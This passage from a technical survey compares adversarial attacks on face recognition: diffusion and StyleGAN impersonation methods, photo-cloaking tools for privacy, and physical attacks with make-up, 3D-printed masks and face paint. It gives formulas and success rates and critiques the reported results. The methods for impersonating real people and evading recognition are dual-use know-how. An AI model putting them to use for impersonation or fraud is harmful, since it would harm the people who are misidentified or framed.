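In Adv-TGD, Ahmadieh and Karimian reversed the region limit by using a mask that confines the edit to the face. They compared four edit regions on a subset of CelebA-HQ with IR152 as the target model, then repeated the comparison with two other generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the transformer-based FLUX.1.

| Region the attack may edit | Stable Diffusion 2.1, ASR (%) | Stable Diffusion 1.5, ASR (%) | FLUX.1, ASR (%) |
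|---|---|---|---|
| Only the pixels with the strongest gradients | 77.5 | 69.0 | 66.5 |
| Face, outlined by landmarks | 87.5 | 86.8 | 79.0 |
| Face and strongest gradients combined | 91.0 | 87.5 | 83.5 |
| Whole image | 88.5 | 84.0 | 84.0 |

Letting the attack edit the whole image, rather than only the area inside the landmark outline, raised success by 1 point with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and by 5 points with FLUX.1, but lowered it by 2.8 points with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Ahmadieh and Karimian do not give the size of the subset, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful. Still, editing the hair and background as well as the face seems to improve success little.

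This agrees with the masking experiments, which showed that recognition models take most of their identity information from the central features. Allowing Adv-Diffusion to edit the centre more freely improved its result by 5.7 points. The two gains are not directly comparable, because Adv-Diffusion already changed the centre to some extent and the attacks use different losses. Even so, neither paper contains evidence that attacking the surroundings works better than attacking the face. The advantage of editing the surroundings is that it is less likely to make the person look like someone else.

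The gradient-only mask did worst with every generator, so gradients alone are a poor guide to where a generator should redraw a face. The mask covers the pixels the surrogates are most sensitive to, but identity also depends on larger structures such as the jawline.

### DiffAttack: no mask at all

In *DiffAttack*, Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) removed the mask and used the diffusion model to edit the whole image. They argue that a mask leaves unnatural halos at its edges, whereas a model that regenerates everything can blend the altered face into the original lighting and background.

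Like Adv-TGD, DiffAttack trains a small set of extra weights inside the denoiser for each pair of people, called a LoRA adapter. If $W$ is one of the network's weight matrices, the adapted matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices that share a small inner dimension $r$, here 16. For a layer with 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the adapter has 32,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. DiffAttack adds these adapters to the layers through which the denoiser takes in its guidance, and leaves all the original weights fixed.

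Each training step starts from the source photograph's latent, noised to a fixed level 60% of the way through the schedule. The adapted network predicts the noise, and the algorithm uses this prediction to compute the clean latent in a single jump. It then decodes the latent, compares the resulting face with the target person's on the three surrogates, and updates only the adapter. Training ends after 45 steps, and the attacker has to repeat it for each new pair.

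### Three identity losses

The main loss is the threshold-based loss from Adv-TGD, without the safety margin. Used alone, it would leave many images barely above the surrogates' thresholds, with little room for error on an unseen model.

A directional loss keeps pushing. Let $e$ be the embedding of the altered face, $e_s$ that of the source and $e_t$ that of the target. For each surrogate, the loss is

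$$L_{dir} = 1 - \cos(e - e_s,\ e_t - e_s)$$

It compares the movement so far with the movement from the source to the target. If all embeddings have length one, this loss is zero only when $e$ equals $e_t$, because the line through $e_s$ and $e_t$ meets the sphere only at those two points.

Suppose the source and target embeddings are perpendicular, and the altered face has a similarity of 0.5 to the source and 0.3 to the target on IRSE50. The threshold loss is zero because 0.3 exceeds the threshold of 0.241, but the directional loss is about 0.43, so training continues to move the face towards the target. This may help transfer in the same way as the wide margin that Qiu and colleagues used for SemanticAdv.

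Source suppression, which Adv-TGD also uses, penalises any similarity to the source above a small margin $m$:

$$L_{src} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(e, e_s) - m\big)$$

In the example, it would push the similarity of 0.5 down.

Ahmadieh and Karimian report that with the threshold loss alone, some faces ended up between the two identities, especially in difficult poses, but they give no figures for DiffAttack. In the Adv-TGD tests, removing the directional loss lowered the success rate from 91.0% to 86.2%.

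None of DiffAttack's three losses rewards resemblance to the source photograph, and source suppression works against it. DiffAttack's total loss contains only these identity terms, whereas Adv-TGD also has a term that keeps the denoiser accurate inside the face. The picture still resembles the original because training starts from the source's latent and stops early. With more steps or a higher learning rate, the loss would not prevent the face from turning into the target's.

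### Results by model

DiffAttack's reported success rates average 84.86% across the four models and two datasets. The table compares them with the rates Liu and colleagues reported for Adv-Diffusion at both noise levels.

| Dataset and target model | Adv-Diffusion, T = 50 (%) | Adv-Diffusion, T = 1000 (%) | DiffAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ, IR152 | 53.33 | 56.71 | 89.50 |
| CelebA-HQ, IRSE50 | 84.11 | 88.45 | 93.65 |
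| CelebA-HQ, FaceNet | 36.84 | 46.63 | 62.63 |
| CelebA-HQ, MobileFace | 73.02 | 78.91 | 95.03 |
| FFHQ, IR152 | 53.42 | 56.90 | 87.72 |
| FFHQ, IRSE50 | 82.91 | 87.73 | 93.45 |
| FFHQ, FaceNet | 32.21 | 40.41 | 62.63 |
| FFHQ, MobileFace | 69.25 | 76.84 | 94.24 |

The two papers use the same test design but apparently not the same pairs. MobileFace matched 9.6% of unaltered FFHQ pairs in Liu and colleagues' test and 4.9% in Ahmadieh and Karimian's. DiffAttack leads by more than 30 points on IR152, which is far too much for such differences to explain. On IRSE50, it leads the $T = 1000$ version by 5 to 6 points, so the choice of people could matter.

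Ahmadieh and Karimian list an average of 57.14% for Adv-Diffusion, which gives DiffAttack a lead of almost 28 points. The Adv-Diffusion paper reports 60.6% at $T = 50$ and 66.6% at $T = 1000$. The deeper setting, $T = 1000$, is the more natural comparison for DiffAttack, which can redraw the whole image, and it reduces the lead to about 18 points.

The average also hides a large gap between models. DiffAttack succeeded about 92% of the time on IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace, but only 63% on FaceNet. As Parlayıcı and colleagues point out, the first three are all InsightFace models and take images of the same size. When one of them is the target, two of the three surrogates come from the same family. None of the surrogates used against FaceNet come from its family, so its result is the best indication of how the attack would do on an unfamiliar system. DiffAIM, a diffusion method for protecting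 photographs, did better on FaceNet in the same comparison, reaching 68.21% on FFHQ and 64.14% on CelebA-HQ.

### Doubts about the reported numbers

Each of DiffAttack's eight success rates is about 0.988 times the corresponding rate for Adv-TGD, which the same researchers had published shortly before. Against IR152 on FFHQ, for example, the rate is 88.80% for Adv-TGD and 87.72% for DiffAttack, and against MobileFace on CelebA-HQ, the rates are 96.20% and 95.03%. This pattern is unexplained, and separate experiments with two different methods would be very unlikely to give the same ratio eight times. Until someone repeats the test, DiffAttack's figures should not count as independent evidence that an unmasked attack works as well as a masked one.

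Two of the baselines, the noise attacks TI-DIM and TIP-IM, show a similar pattern. All 16 of their rates in the DiffAttack paper equal 0.97 times those that Wang and colleagues reported with Adv-CPG. The comparison therefore can't be treated as a new test of those attacks under DiffAttack's conditions.

The mask comparison in the Adv-TGD paper provides a partial check, because the whole-image version of Adv-TGD is nearly the same method as DiffAttack. That version succeeded against IR152 on 88.5% of the CelebA-HQ subset, close to DiffAttack's 89.5%, so high success rates for unmasked editing are plausible, at least on that model.

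### Image quality without a mask

DiffAttack had the highest SSIM of the six methods in its paper's comparison, at 0.961, but the second-worst FID and PSNR.

| Attack | FID (lower is better) | PSNR (dB, higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Diffusion | 22.58 | 28.85 | 0.805 |
| Adv-CPG | 26.07 | 29.99 | 0.897 |
| DiffAttack | 27.58 | 24.54 | 0.961 |

Ahmadieh and Karimian conclude that whole-image editing preserves the background and avoids visible edges, but their Adv-TGD paper describes the whole-image version as a strong attack with "severe background distortion". That version had a PSNR of 23.54 and an SSIM of 0.958, almost the same as DiffAttack, while the best face mask reached 28.18 and 0.979. By these measures, masking the edit produced better images, even if it left visible edges.

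Leaving out the mask saves time. The whole-image version of Adv-TGD took 42 seconds per image on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 88 seconds for the version with the best mask. Adv-Diffusion needed only about 31 seconds per image on an RTX 3090, a less powerful processor, although Ahmadieh and Karimian criticise its step-by-step optimisation as slow.

The DiffAttack paper's only evidence of transfer to a commercial system is a few individual images with their Face++ confidence scores. It highlights DiffAttack images that scored 76.6 and 76.1 out of 100, but the highest score it mentions, 78.4, belongs to an Adv-Diffusion image. A few chosen images can't establish which attack transfers better to Face++. The Adv-TGD study tested Face++ with 100 pairs from each dataset, a design that would also have suited DiffAttack.

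Ahmadieh and Karimian call the altered image visually indistinguishable from the source, but they also say that the faces "successfully mimic diverse targets", which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. With no mask and no loss that protects the source's features, DiffAttack can reshape the eyes and jaw, and its high SSIM could come largely from an unchanged background. Ahmadieh and Karimian did not ask human viewers whether they saw the source or the target.

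## Choosing a latent space for photo protection: GIFT

People can also use these attack techniques to protect their own photos from face recognition. Some companies collect face pictures from the web and sell searches that identify a stranger from a photo. A user can alter a photo before posting it so that unknown recognition systems fail to match it to them, while friends still recognise them.

Transfer matters even more for photo protection than for impersonation. Someone protecting a photo doesn't know which systems will process it, gets no feedback, and is identified if any of them finds a match, while an impostor has to mislead only one system once and can usually see whether it worked. Image quality matters more too, since few people would post a portrait with visible noise or a visibly altered jawline. The face must also remain recognisable to people.

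Privacy requires dodging, but most protection methods use impersonation, which can leave a photo still matching the user. Protected photos can also match one another. *Protego* (2025) reports that, with earlier methods, searching with one protected photo can retrieve the same person's others with high accuracy. Moving all of a user's photos towards the same target would have this effect.

### Searching the whole latent code

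Earlier methods often hid the adversarial change in make-up. AMT-GAN copies the make-up from a reference picture, and CLIP2Protect, a StyleGAN method from 2023, adds make-up that the user describes in words. CLIP2Protect changes only the codes for StyleGAN's later layers, which control make-up. *Transferable Adversarial Facial Images for Privacy Protection* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) argues that such local edits affect identity too little to transfer well. Its method, GIFT, searches the codes for all layers, including the early ones that control pose, hairstyle and face shape. GIFT needs a photo of a person to impersonate, but no make-up picture or text.

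GIFT first inverts the user's photo. An encoder predicts a code, and 1,200 optimisation steps refine it until StyleGAN2 closely reproduces the photo. Another 50 steps then change the code $w$ to minimise

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[1-\cos\big(f_k(T(G(w))),\ f_k(x_t)\big)\Big] + 0.01\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S(G(w)),\ S(x)\big)$$

The first term is the distance to the target person, averaged over $K$ surrogates, with random resizing and noise $T$ to vary the inputs. The second term, which the paper calls key landmark regularization, is meant to preserve the user's visual identity. A segmentation network $S$ labels each pixel as skin, eye, nose and so on, and the cross-entropy CE penalises differences between the new image's labels and the original's.

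If the search narrowed the eyes, for example, the labels of some pixels would change from eye to skin and the penalty would rise. A new eye colour or skin texture would leave the labels unchanged. The penalty therefore preserves the outlines of the features, but different people can have similar outlines. Li and colleagues show example faces that visibly change identity without the penalty, but they did not test whether viewers still recognise the person with it.

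The GIFT experiments compared global with local search by running each on one surrogate and testing the results on the other three models, at FARs of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Global search transferred better, which fits the evidence from landmark-guided cutout that spreading an attack across the face helps. But global search can also change the shape of the face, so some of the improvement may come from making the face actually look more like the target.

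### Comparing W, W+ and F

A whole-face edit depends on the latent space both to reproduce the photo and to carry out the attack. A W code is a single vector and a W+ code has one vector per layer, while a code in the F space consists of feature maps from inside the generator. Like a diffusion latent, these maps keep the layout of the image, so the code can record what belongs at each position.

Li and colleagues ran GIFT in all three spaces. They report image quality as numbers but show transfer only in plots.

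| Latent space | Average FID (lower is better) | Transfer to unseen models |
|---|---|---|
| W | 42.14 | Highest |
| W+ | 39.97 | Lowest |
| F | 31.26 | High |

GIFT uses F because F gave much better images than W with a small loss of transfer. The images are probably better because F reproduces the photo most faithfully of the three spaces, so the attack can make a fairly small change to an accurate copy. A single W vector can't describe every strand of hair or object in the background, so the image already differs from the photo before the attack begins. F is the hardest of the three to edit in a controlled way, which is a drawback in ordinary photo editing. This is much less of a problem for GIFT because it doesn't try to change a named attribute such as age or a smile.

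The FID scores support this explanation. In F, FID stayed between 31.12 and 31.42 whichever model was the target, and in W it varied by little more than a point. Since the surrogates differ but the reconstruction is the same, reconstruction may account for most of the score. The paper doesn't report the FID of reconstructed but unedited photos, which would settle the question.

The results for W+ are harder to explain. Attacks in W+ transferred slightly better than those in W for GenAP's patches, but worse for GIFT's whole faces. Overfitting due to its greater freedom may not be the full explanation, because F offers at least as much freedom and still transfers well. The paper also describes W+ as having worse image quality than both other spaces, but reports better FID scores for W+ than for W.

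### GIFT's results on unseen models and commercial services

GIFT was tested on 1,000 CelebA-HQ photos and 332 from LADN, a make-up dataset, with the usual three surrogates and one unseen model. Its average impersonation rate was 89.73%, compared with 64.90% for CLIP2Protect and 4.61% for unaltered photos. On CelebA-HQ, its rate exceeded 90% on three models but was only 63.5% on FaceNet.

These rates use the inherited thresholds. Parlayıcı and colleagues found no published evaluation script for GIFT, but its attack code feeds whole photographs to the models, so the thresholds are probably too low. The verification results also don't show how often a protected photo still matched its owner, and GIFT's loss doesn't penalise such a match.

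Li and colleagues tested 1,000 protected CelebA-HQ photos on Face++, Aliyun and Tencent, and plotted each service's average confidence score for a match with the target person. GIFT scored highest, and they reported an average improvement of 10% over earlier methods. They did not report how many photos passed as the target.

### DiffAIM: guiding only the last denoising steps

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection*, found that GIFT often left visible artefacts. Their method, DiffAIM, edits a diffusion latent instead. It adds noise to the photo's latent and records the noise needed at each step to recover the original exactly. It then denoises the latent while pushing it towards the target person.

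DiffAIM gives more weight to surrogates that still resist. If $s_k$ is the similarity to the target on surrogate $k$, the weight is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{1-s_k}}{\sum_j e^{1-s_j}}$$

With similarities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the weights are about 0.27, 0.33 and 0.40. A further term moves the denoiser's internal features away from those of the source photo. The researchers first tried to lower the similarity to the source as measured by the recognition models, but this caused artefacts around the eyes and mouth. Another term keeps the denoiser's self-attention maps, which reflect the structure of the image, close to the originals.

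The push acts only during the last 20 of 100 denoising steps. A diffusion model forms the overall shape of a face early and fills in details around the eyes, nose and cheeks later. Starting the push earlier raised the success rate but distorted the face.

The table compares impersonation rates from the GIFT paper with those that Wang and colleagues report for GIFT and DiffAIM.

| Test | GIFT, own paper (%) | GIFT, DiffAIM paper (%) | DiffAIM (%) |
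|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ, IR152 | 92.50 | 75.50 | 84.90 |
| CelebA-HQ, FaceNet | 63.50 | 65.30 | 79.70 |
| LADN, IR152 | 98.20 | 76.20 | 76.21 |
| LADN, FaceNet | 85.03 | 69.88 | 71.69 |
| Average of all eight tests | 89.73 | 81.27 | 86.13 |
| Target ranked first in a gallery | 57.1 | 24.7 | 35.0 |

DiffAIM transfers better than GIFT on average only if one uses the lower figures for GIFT, so this advantage is uncertain. Its advantage in image quality is clearer, with an FID of 15.56 compared with 46.20 for GIFT in the same test. DiffAIM's average confidence scores for the target were about 72 out of 100 on Face++ and 55 on Aliyun.

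The last row of the table matters most for privacy. The gallery contained another photo of each user, and DiffAIM's target was the top match only 35% of the time. In the other 65%, the user was still protected if the top match was a stranger, but not if it was the user's own photo. Neither paper reports how often each happened.

### When denoising erases the protection

A diffusion model can remove the protective change while it generates the image, because a small adversarial change can look like noise. Researchers call this diffusion purification and also use it as a defence.

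Salar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification*, counter it by changing the denoiser's guidance. Stable Diffusion normally receives a text embedding, or the embedding of an empty text when there is no prompt. Their method learns a separate replacement $\varnothing_t$ for the empty embedding at each step, so that denoising retraces the path of the original photo:

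$$\min_{\varnothing_t}\ \|z_{t-1} - \bar z_{t-1}(\varnothing_t)\|^2$$

Here $z_{t-1}$ is the latent recorded while adding noise to the photo, and $\bar z_{t-1}$ is the one that denoising produces. The method then freezes these embeddings and optimises the noisy latent to impersonate the target. The embeddings steer the denoiser towards the details of this photo instead of a typical clean face, so the denoiser also keeps more of the adversarial change.

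The method reached an average impersonation rate of 79.17%, compared with 51.05% for DiffProtect, an earlier diffusion method. DiffProtect uses a different kind of diffusion model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the embeddings. The paper's ablation is better evidence of that effect. Success was higher with the learned embeddings, especially when the attack began at a deeper noise level, where the denoiser had more steps to erase the change.

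A self-attention term, similar to DiffAIM's, preserves the structure of the user's face. Removing it raised the attack's success rate but lowered image quality, which again suggests that part of an impersonation attack's strength can come from making the face look like the target. The paper describes the test images as aligned, but Parlayıcı and colleagues found that the released code only crops them to the detector's box.

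Impersonation also raises an ethical problem, because someone else's photos may be matched to a real person. Salar and colleagues therefore tested a computer-generated face as the target, and average protection across the four models was 87.7%.

### MASQUE: make-up without a target person

In *MASQUE*, Kwon and Zhang (2025) dropped the target. They argue that matching a target offers little protection if that person isn't in the operator's database, and that it lets a user frame someone. Their method adds digital make-up from a text prompt such as "red lipstick" and confines the change to the relevant part of the face.

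MASQUE needs a second photo $\tilde x$ of the same user. It minimises

$$L = 0.1\cos\big(f(x'),\ f(\tilde x)\big) + \mathrm{LPIPS}(x', x)$$

The first term lowers the similarity that the recognition models compute between the protected photo $x'$ and the second photo, while the second term keeps $x'$ visually close to the original $x$. If both terms used the original, the two goals would conflict directly.

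Kwon and Zhang tested 100 people from each of two datasets and compared every protected photo with a third photo that the method had not used. The table gives average dodging rates in verification on unseen models.

| Method | Dodging success (%) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photos | 12.38 |
| CLIP2Protect, impersonation version | 18.88 |
| AMT-GAN | 32.13 |
| CLIP2Protect, dodging version | 34.25 |
| DiffAM | 48.75 |
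| TIP-IM | 49.63 |
| MASQUE without the second photo | 72.00 |
| MASQUE | 84.92 |

The impersonation version of CLIP2Protect protected only a few more photos than leaving them unaltered did, although other papers report that it impersonates the target about 65% of the time. The datasets differ, but a high impersonation rate clearly does not guarantee privacy. The comparison favours MASQUE because most of the other methods were designed for a different goal, but MASQUE also beat the dodging version of CLIP2Protect by about 50 points. Kwon and Zhang did not test MASQUE against make-up removal or models trained to recognise its images.

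### Flux-Guard: editing and protecting in one pass

Many people now restyle their portraits with AI tools, which usually leave enough of the face for a recognition system to match. *Flux-Guard*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), combines restyling with protection in FLUX.1. The first 20 of its 25 generation steps carry out a text request for changes such as new hair colour or glasses, and the last five push the face towards a target person.

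The strength of the push depends on how visible it has become. If $p$ is the perceptual distance between the protected image and the same edit without protection, the weight of the attack is

$$\omega = 0.05 + \frac{0.95}{1+e^{20(p-0.3)}}$$

The weight is about 0.89 at a distance of 0.2 but only 0.16 at 0.4. The attack can therefore be stronger on photos where the change is hard to notice and weaker on others.

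Flux-Guard's average impersonation rate on CelebA-HQ was 86.5%, compared with 78.2% for the method of Salar and colleagues. Its lead was much smaller on FaceNet, at 62.9% against 60.5%. The baseline on CelebA-HQ was also high, with 23.1% of unaltered photos already matching the target on MobileFace. Wang and colleagues report that after JPEG compression, blurring and diffusion purification, Flux-Guard still had the highest success rate of the methods they compared. They did not test the text edits without the attack, so it is unknown how much the new hair or glasses contributed.

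### Posted photos stay fixed while models change

After the operator of a face recognition system has copied a photo, the user can't improve its protection, but the operator can try every later recognition model on the copy. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) studied this asymmetry with two photo-protection tools, Fawkes and LowKey. In its setting, the operator stores a user's altered photos and later tries to identify the user from an unaltered picture, such as one from a security camera.

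The operator could often succeed by waiting for a newer recognition model. Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against MagFace, a model from March 2021. LowKey still worked against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP fine-tuned on faces. Updating the tool didn't protect users who had already posted photos. When half of a user's photos had noise from the old version of Fawkes and half had noise from the new one, the model that the new version was designed to defeat misidentified the user only 6% of the time.

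An operator who can run the protection tool can train a model to resist it without waiting. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered photos of other people with Fawkes and LowKey and trained a model to give the altered and original versions similar embeddings. Before this training, the model made errors on 55 to 77% of protected users' test pictures, compared with 8% of unprotected users' pictures. Afterwards, protected users were no harder to identify than anyone else. A separate detector found altered photos with 99.8% precision and recall, so using the tool could attract attention.

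The parallel with GIFT and its successors is close but not exact, because those papers usually search with the altered photo and compare it with an ordinary one. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that this kind of evasion normally favours the evader, who can adapt to the system in use. A user who posts a photo loses that advantage, because the operator can repeat the search years later.

More recently, Parlayıcı and colleagues tested MIM noise on three newer recognition models that had not served as surrogates. After alignment, dodging succeeded for only 1.9% of photos, far fewer than on the four standard models. Including alignment in the optimisation raised the rate on the newer models to 47.3%, so much of the loss came from preprocessing. These results cover only noise. Latent edits may last longer, but models hardened with StyleAT can recognise some faces protected that way. Users also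 have to protect every photo, because Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single unaltered picture online could greatly reduce the protection of the others.

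## Attacks worn on the face: makeup, face paint and 3D-printed masks

Someone standing in front of a camera can alter only their own appearance, and the alteration has to survive being photographed, whereas someone who protects a photo before posting it controls every pixel of the file. The forehead patch and GenAP's printed glasses had the same limitation. Make-up, face paint and 3D-printed masks follow the shape of the face more closely than a flat patch does, but they still don't appear on camera exactly as they were designed on the computer.

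### From image file to worn object

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how information is lost when a digital pattern is made into a physical object, and again when that object is turned back into a digital image. In the first step, printers and paints reproduce only some of the colours on a screen, and printed or painted surfaces reflect light differently from skin. A pattern designed on a flat image also has to stretch over the nose and cheeks, where it moves whenever the wearer talks or smiles.

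In the second conversion, turning the head hides part of the pattern, distance leaves fewer pixels to record it, and lighting changes its colours. *Face De-Identification* also lists effects from the camera, including lens distortion, sensor noise, white balance and compression. The wearer can't adjust the pattern for any of these once it is on their face.

The obvious way to measure the total loss in success is to compare an attack's success rate on digital images with its success rate on photographs of people wearing it. This works only if both tests use the same recognition model, task and threshold, and similar photographs. Few studies meet these conditions.

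### Averaging over simulated conditions

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the standard remedy, which they call expectation over transformation. The attacker simulates many viewing conditions and optimises the average result. For impersonation, the objective becomes

$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\cos\big(f(t(p)),\ f(x_t)\big)\big]$$

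Here $p$ is the pattern, and $t$ is a randomly chosen condition that turns the pattern into a picture of the wearer. The set $\mathcal{T}$ may include rotations, distances, brightness levels and colour errors. The algorithm draws new conditions at every step, because it can't compute the average over all of them.

Suppose one pattern gives a similarity of 0.60 from the front and 0.10 when the wearer turns, while another gives 0.40 and 0.35. Optimising only for the front view would select the first pattern. Optimising the average over both poses would select the second, whose average is 0.375 compared with 0.35 for the first. With a threshold of 0.30, the second pattern matches in both poses.

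Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a general image classifier to which they had full access, not on faces. They computed surface patterns designed to make the classifier mistake 3D objects for something else. In simulation, the classifier gave the intended wrong answer for 83.4% of random views. They then printed two objects and photographed each 100 times. The classifier gave the intended wrong answer for 82% of the photographs of one object and 59% of the other. The method can therefore work on real objects, but two objects are too few to estimate how much the success rate typically drops after printing.

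The method doesn't guarantee that an attack will work outside the simulated range of conditions, and covering a wider range generally requires a more visible change. Faces are also harder to simulate than rigid objects. Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out that flat stickers optimised this way work poorly given the shape and movement of a face.

Averaging can also improve transfer between models. Yang and colleagues compared flat patches with and without it while developing AT3D, their attack with 3D-printed masks. When they computed patches for the eye area on ArcFace, averaging raised digital impersonation success on MobileFace from 26.25% to 49%. It helped in all 36 of their transfer comparisons, probably for the same reason that input diversity helps noise attacks.

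### Adv-Makeup: generated eye shadow

*Adv-Makeup* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trains a generator to draw eye shadow that makes a face recognition model match the wearer to a chosen person. The generator changes only the area around the eyes, which the researchers chose partly because recognition models rely on it.

The generator takes the eye region of a photograph and adds eye shadow to it. A second network compares the result with photographs of real eye make-up, which pushes the generator towards natural designs. Other losses blend the region into the face by penalising abrupt changes at its edge and differences in style from the rest of the photograph. The attack loss is one minus the similarity to the target person.

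For transfer, Yin and colleagues used meta-learning, as TCA² later did. With one of three surrogates held back at each step, the algorithm makes a trial update of the generator's parameters $\theta$ for each of the other two:

$$\theta_i = \theta - a\,\nabla L_i(\theta)$$

Here $L_i$ is the attack loss on surrogate $i$ and $a$ is the step size. The algorithm then measures the loss $L_h$ on the held-back model with the trial parameters, and makes the real update using the gradient of

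$$\sum_{i=1}^{2}\big[L_i(\theta) + L_h(\theta_i)\big]$$

If a trial update helps on its own surrogate but hurts on the held-back one, the second term counts against it.

Yin and colleagues tested digital images on a fourth model at a nominal FAR of 0.01. The table shows impersonation rates on a dataset of make-up photographs, with 100 source faces and 10 targets. The researchers confined the noise to the same eye region.

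| Attack | IR152 (%) | IRSE50 (%) | FaceNet (%) | MobileFace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM noise around the eyes | 13.43 | 40.92 | 9.73 | 52.36 |
| Hat sticker (AdvHat) | 8.04 | 34.22 | 12.21 | 41.36 |
| Adv-Makeup without meta-learning | 21.43 | 56.17 | 32.61 | 61.62 |
| Adv-Makeup | 23.25 | 59.06 | 33.17 | 63.74 |

Meta-learning added less than 3 points on every model, so most of the lead over noise comes from the generator and from using several surrogates. On LFW, Adv-Makeup reached only 6 to 22% and beat the best competing attack by less than 3 points.

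Some of the difference between the datasets may come from pairs that match even without an attack, which the comparison doesn't account for. On the make-up photographs, even a one-step noise attack, which is usually weak, succeeded for 32% of pairs on MobileFace.

In the physical trial, 20 people, balanced by sex and age, wore the eye shadow to impersonate 20 others. Their photographs were submitted to Face++ and Microsoft's recognition service, neither of which was used as a surrogate. Adv-Makeup outperformed printed hats and glasses across a range of confidence thresholds, which is evidence that it transfers to commercial systems. Yin and colleagues report these results only as curves, and for turned heads they give only example photographs with their scores. The digital success rates are for other models, so it is unknown how much the success rate falls when the make-up is physically worn.

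### AT3D: searching a 3D face model

AT3D covers part of the attacker's face with a printed mask that has its own shape and colours. Directly optimising the position and colour of every point on the mask involves thousands of variables and often produces a jagged surface.

Yang and colleagues instead searched the coefficients of a statistical model of 3D faces. It describes the shape $S$ and surface colour $T$ of a face as an average plus weighted standard variations:

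$$S = \bar S + B_{id}\,\alpha + B_{exp}\,\beta, \qquad T = \bar T + B_{tex}\,\tau$$

The matrices $B$ contain the variations in identity, expression and colour. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\tau$ have 80, 64 and 80 numbers, so 224 numbers describe a face, compared with 512 for a StyleGAN code in W. As in GenAP, the search can produce only face-like results. With $R$ as the function that draws the 3D face as a picture and $M$ as the region the mask covers, the objective for impersonation is

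$$\max_{\alpha,\beta,\tau}\ \cos\big(f(M \odot R(S,T) + (1-M) \odot x),\ f(x_t)\big)$$

The digital tests used 400 CelebA-HQ pairs and three regions: the eyes, the eyes and nose, and the lower face. The table shows impersonation rates for the first two regions, with ArcFace as the surrogate. The flat patch is the version averaged over simulated conditions.

| Region and method | ArcFace, white-box (%) | MobileFace (%) | CosFace (%) | Commercial service (%) |
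|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes, flat patch | 99.00 | 49.00 | 34.50 | 16.25 |
| Eyes, every surface point | 63.25 | 46.00 | 37.75 | 28.00 |
| Eyes, face-model coefficients | 96.50 | 71.00 | 59.00 | 53.75 |
| Eyes and nose, flat patch | 99.50 | 87.75 | 73.75 | 36.25 |
| Eyes and nose, every surface point | 96.75 | 86.00 | 83.50 | 75.00 |
| Eyes and nose, face-model coefficients | 100.00 | 95.00 | 82.00 | 87.00 |

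The flat patch over the eyes clearly overfitted, since it nearly always misled ArcFace but rarely the commercial service. The search over every surface point failed on more than a third of pairs even on ArcFace, so weak optimisation explains much of its poor transfer. Searching the coefficients largely solved both the overfitting and the weak optimisation, though not for every model. On the lower face, the flat patch did better on CosFace, with 29.25% against 21.75%.

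Shape and colour contributed about equally. For the eye region on MobileFace, changing only the shape gave 57.75%, changing only the colour gave 57%, and changing both gave 71%.

As with GenAP, resemblance to the target may explain part of AT3D's success, since the search starts from a 3D reconstruction of the target's face. The comparison doesn't include a mask that simply copies the target's eyes and nose, so it's unclear how much the optimisation adds. The regions that worked best are also the ones people look at most, so AT3D is poor evidence about identity-insensitive regions.

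Yang and colleagues tested 50 pairs of attackers and targets in their physical trial, while the seven earlier attacks in their comparison had between 3 and 30 physical tests each. They photographed the wearers with a fixed camera in natural light and sent the pictures to three commercial recognition services. The mask raised the average similarity to the target from 22 to 82 out of 100 on one service, from 9 to 84 on another and from 24 to 75 on the third.

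These are large increases on systems that the attack had not used as surrogates. But the digital results are success rates and the physical results are average scores, so again the loss from printing and wearing the mask can't be calculated.

AT3D's published objective models only part of the path from object to image, although *Face De-Identification* credits it with modelling that path. The algorithm renders the mask with the pose and lighting estimated from the attacker's photograph, and does not simulate printing errors, sensor noise or compression. Wang and colleagues' survey lists no robustness technique for either AT3D or Adv-Makeup. Smooth, face-like designs may still work reasonably well on camera without one, as GaP's soft blobs did.

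### Adversarial Camouflage: one pattern for every face

Adversarial Camouflage is a dodging attack meant to protect people from surveillance in public. Borsukiewicz and colleagues wanted a single face-paint pattern that works for anyone. It also had to be simple enough to paint by hand, so they considered only stripes and chevrons, defined by their width, angle and colours. One version allowed any colour, and a constrained version allowed only a fixed set.

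The algorithm blends a pattern $P$ into many people's photographs and adjusts it to lower the average similarity between each altered photograph $x'_b$ and a reference $r_b$ for the same person:

$$\min_{P}\ \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\cos\big(f(x'_b),\ f(r_b)\big)$$

$B$ is the number of photographs in a batch. The method doesn't average over simulated viewing conditions, although the varied photographs in LFW may have a similar effect. Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested slight changes to the colours, widths and angles of finished patterns. These usually changed recognition accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, so small painting errors should not weaken the attack much.

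They optimised patterns on four models and tested the best ones on ten. Before painting anyone, they had an image generator, GPT-5.2, redraw 92 LFW photographs with the patterns painted on the people's faces. Redrawing the photographs without a pattern hardly affected recognition, so the generator itself was not hiding people's identities.

The physical trial had 20 participants from several ethnic groups, photographed from the front, from both sides, and with the chin up and down, at two distances. This produced 1,120 photographs. The table gives the share of faces recognised correctly, averaged over the ten models.

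| Pattern | Generated images (%) | Real painted faces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Random | 88.0 | 94.9 |
| Optimised stripes, constrained colours | 69.3 | 82.8 |
| Optimised chevrons, any colours | 26.2 | 80.2 |

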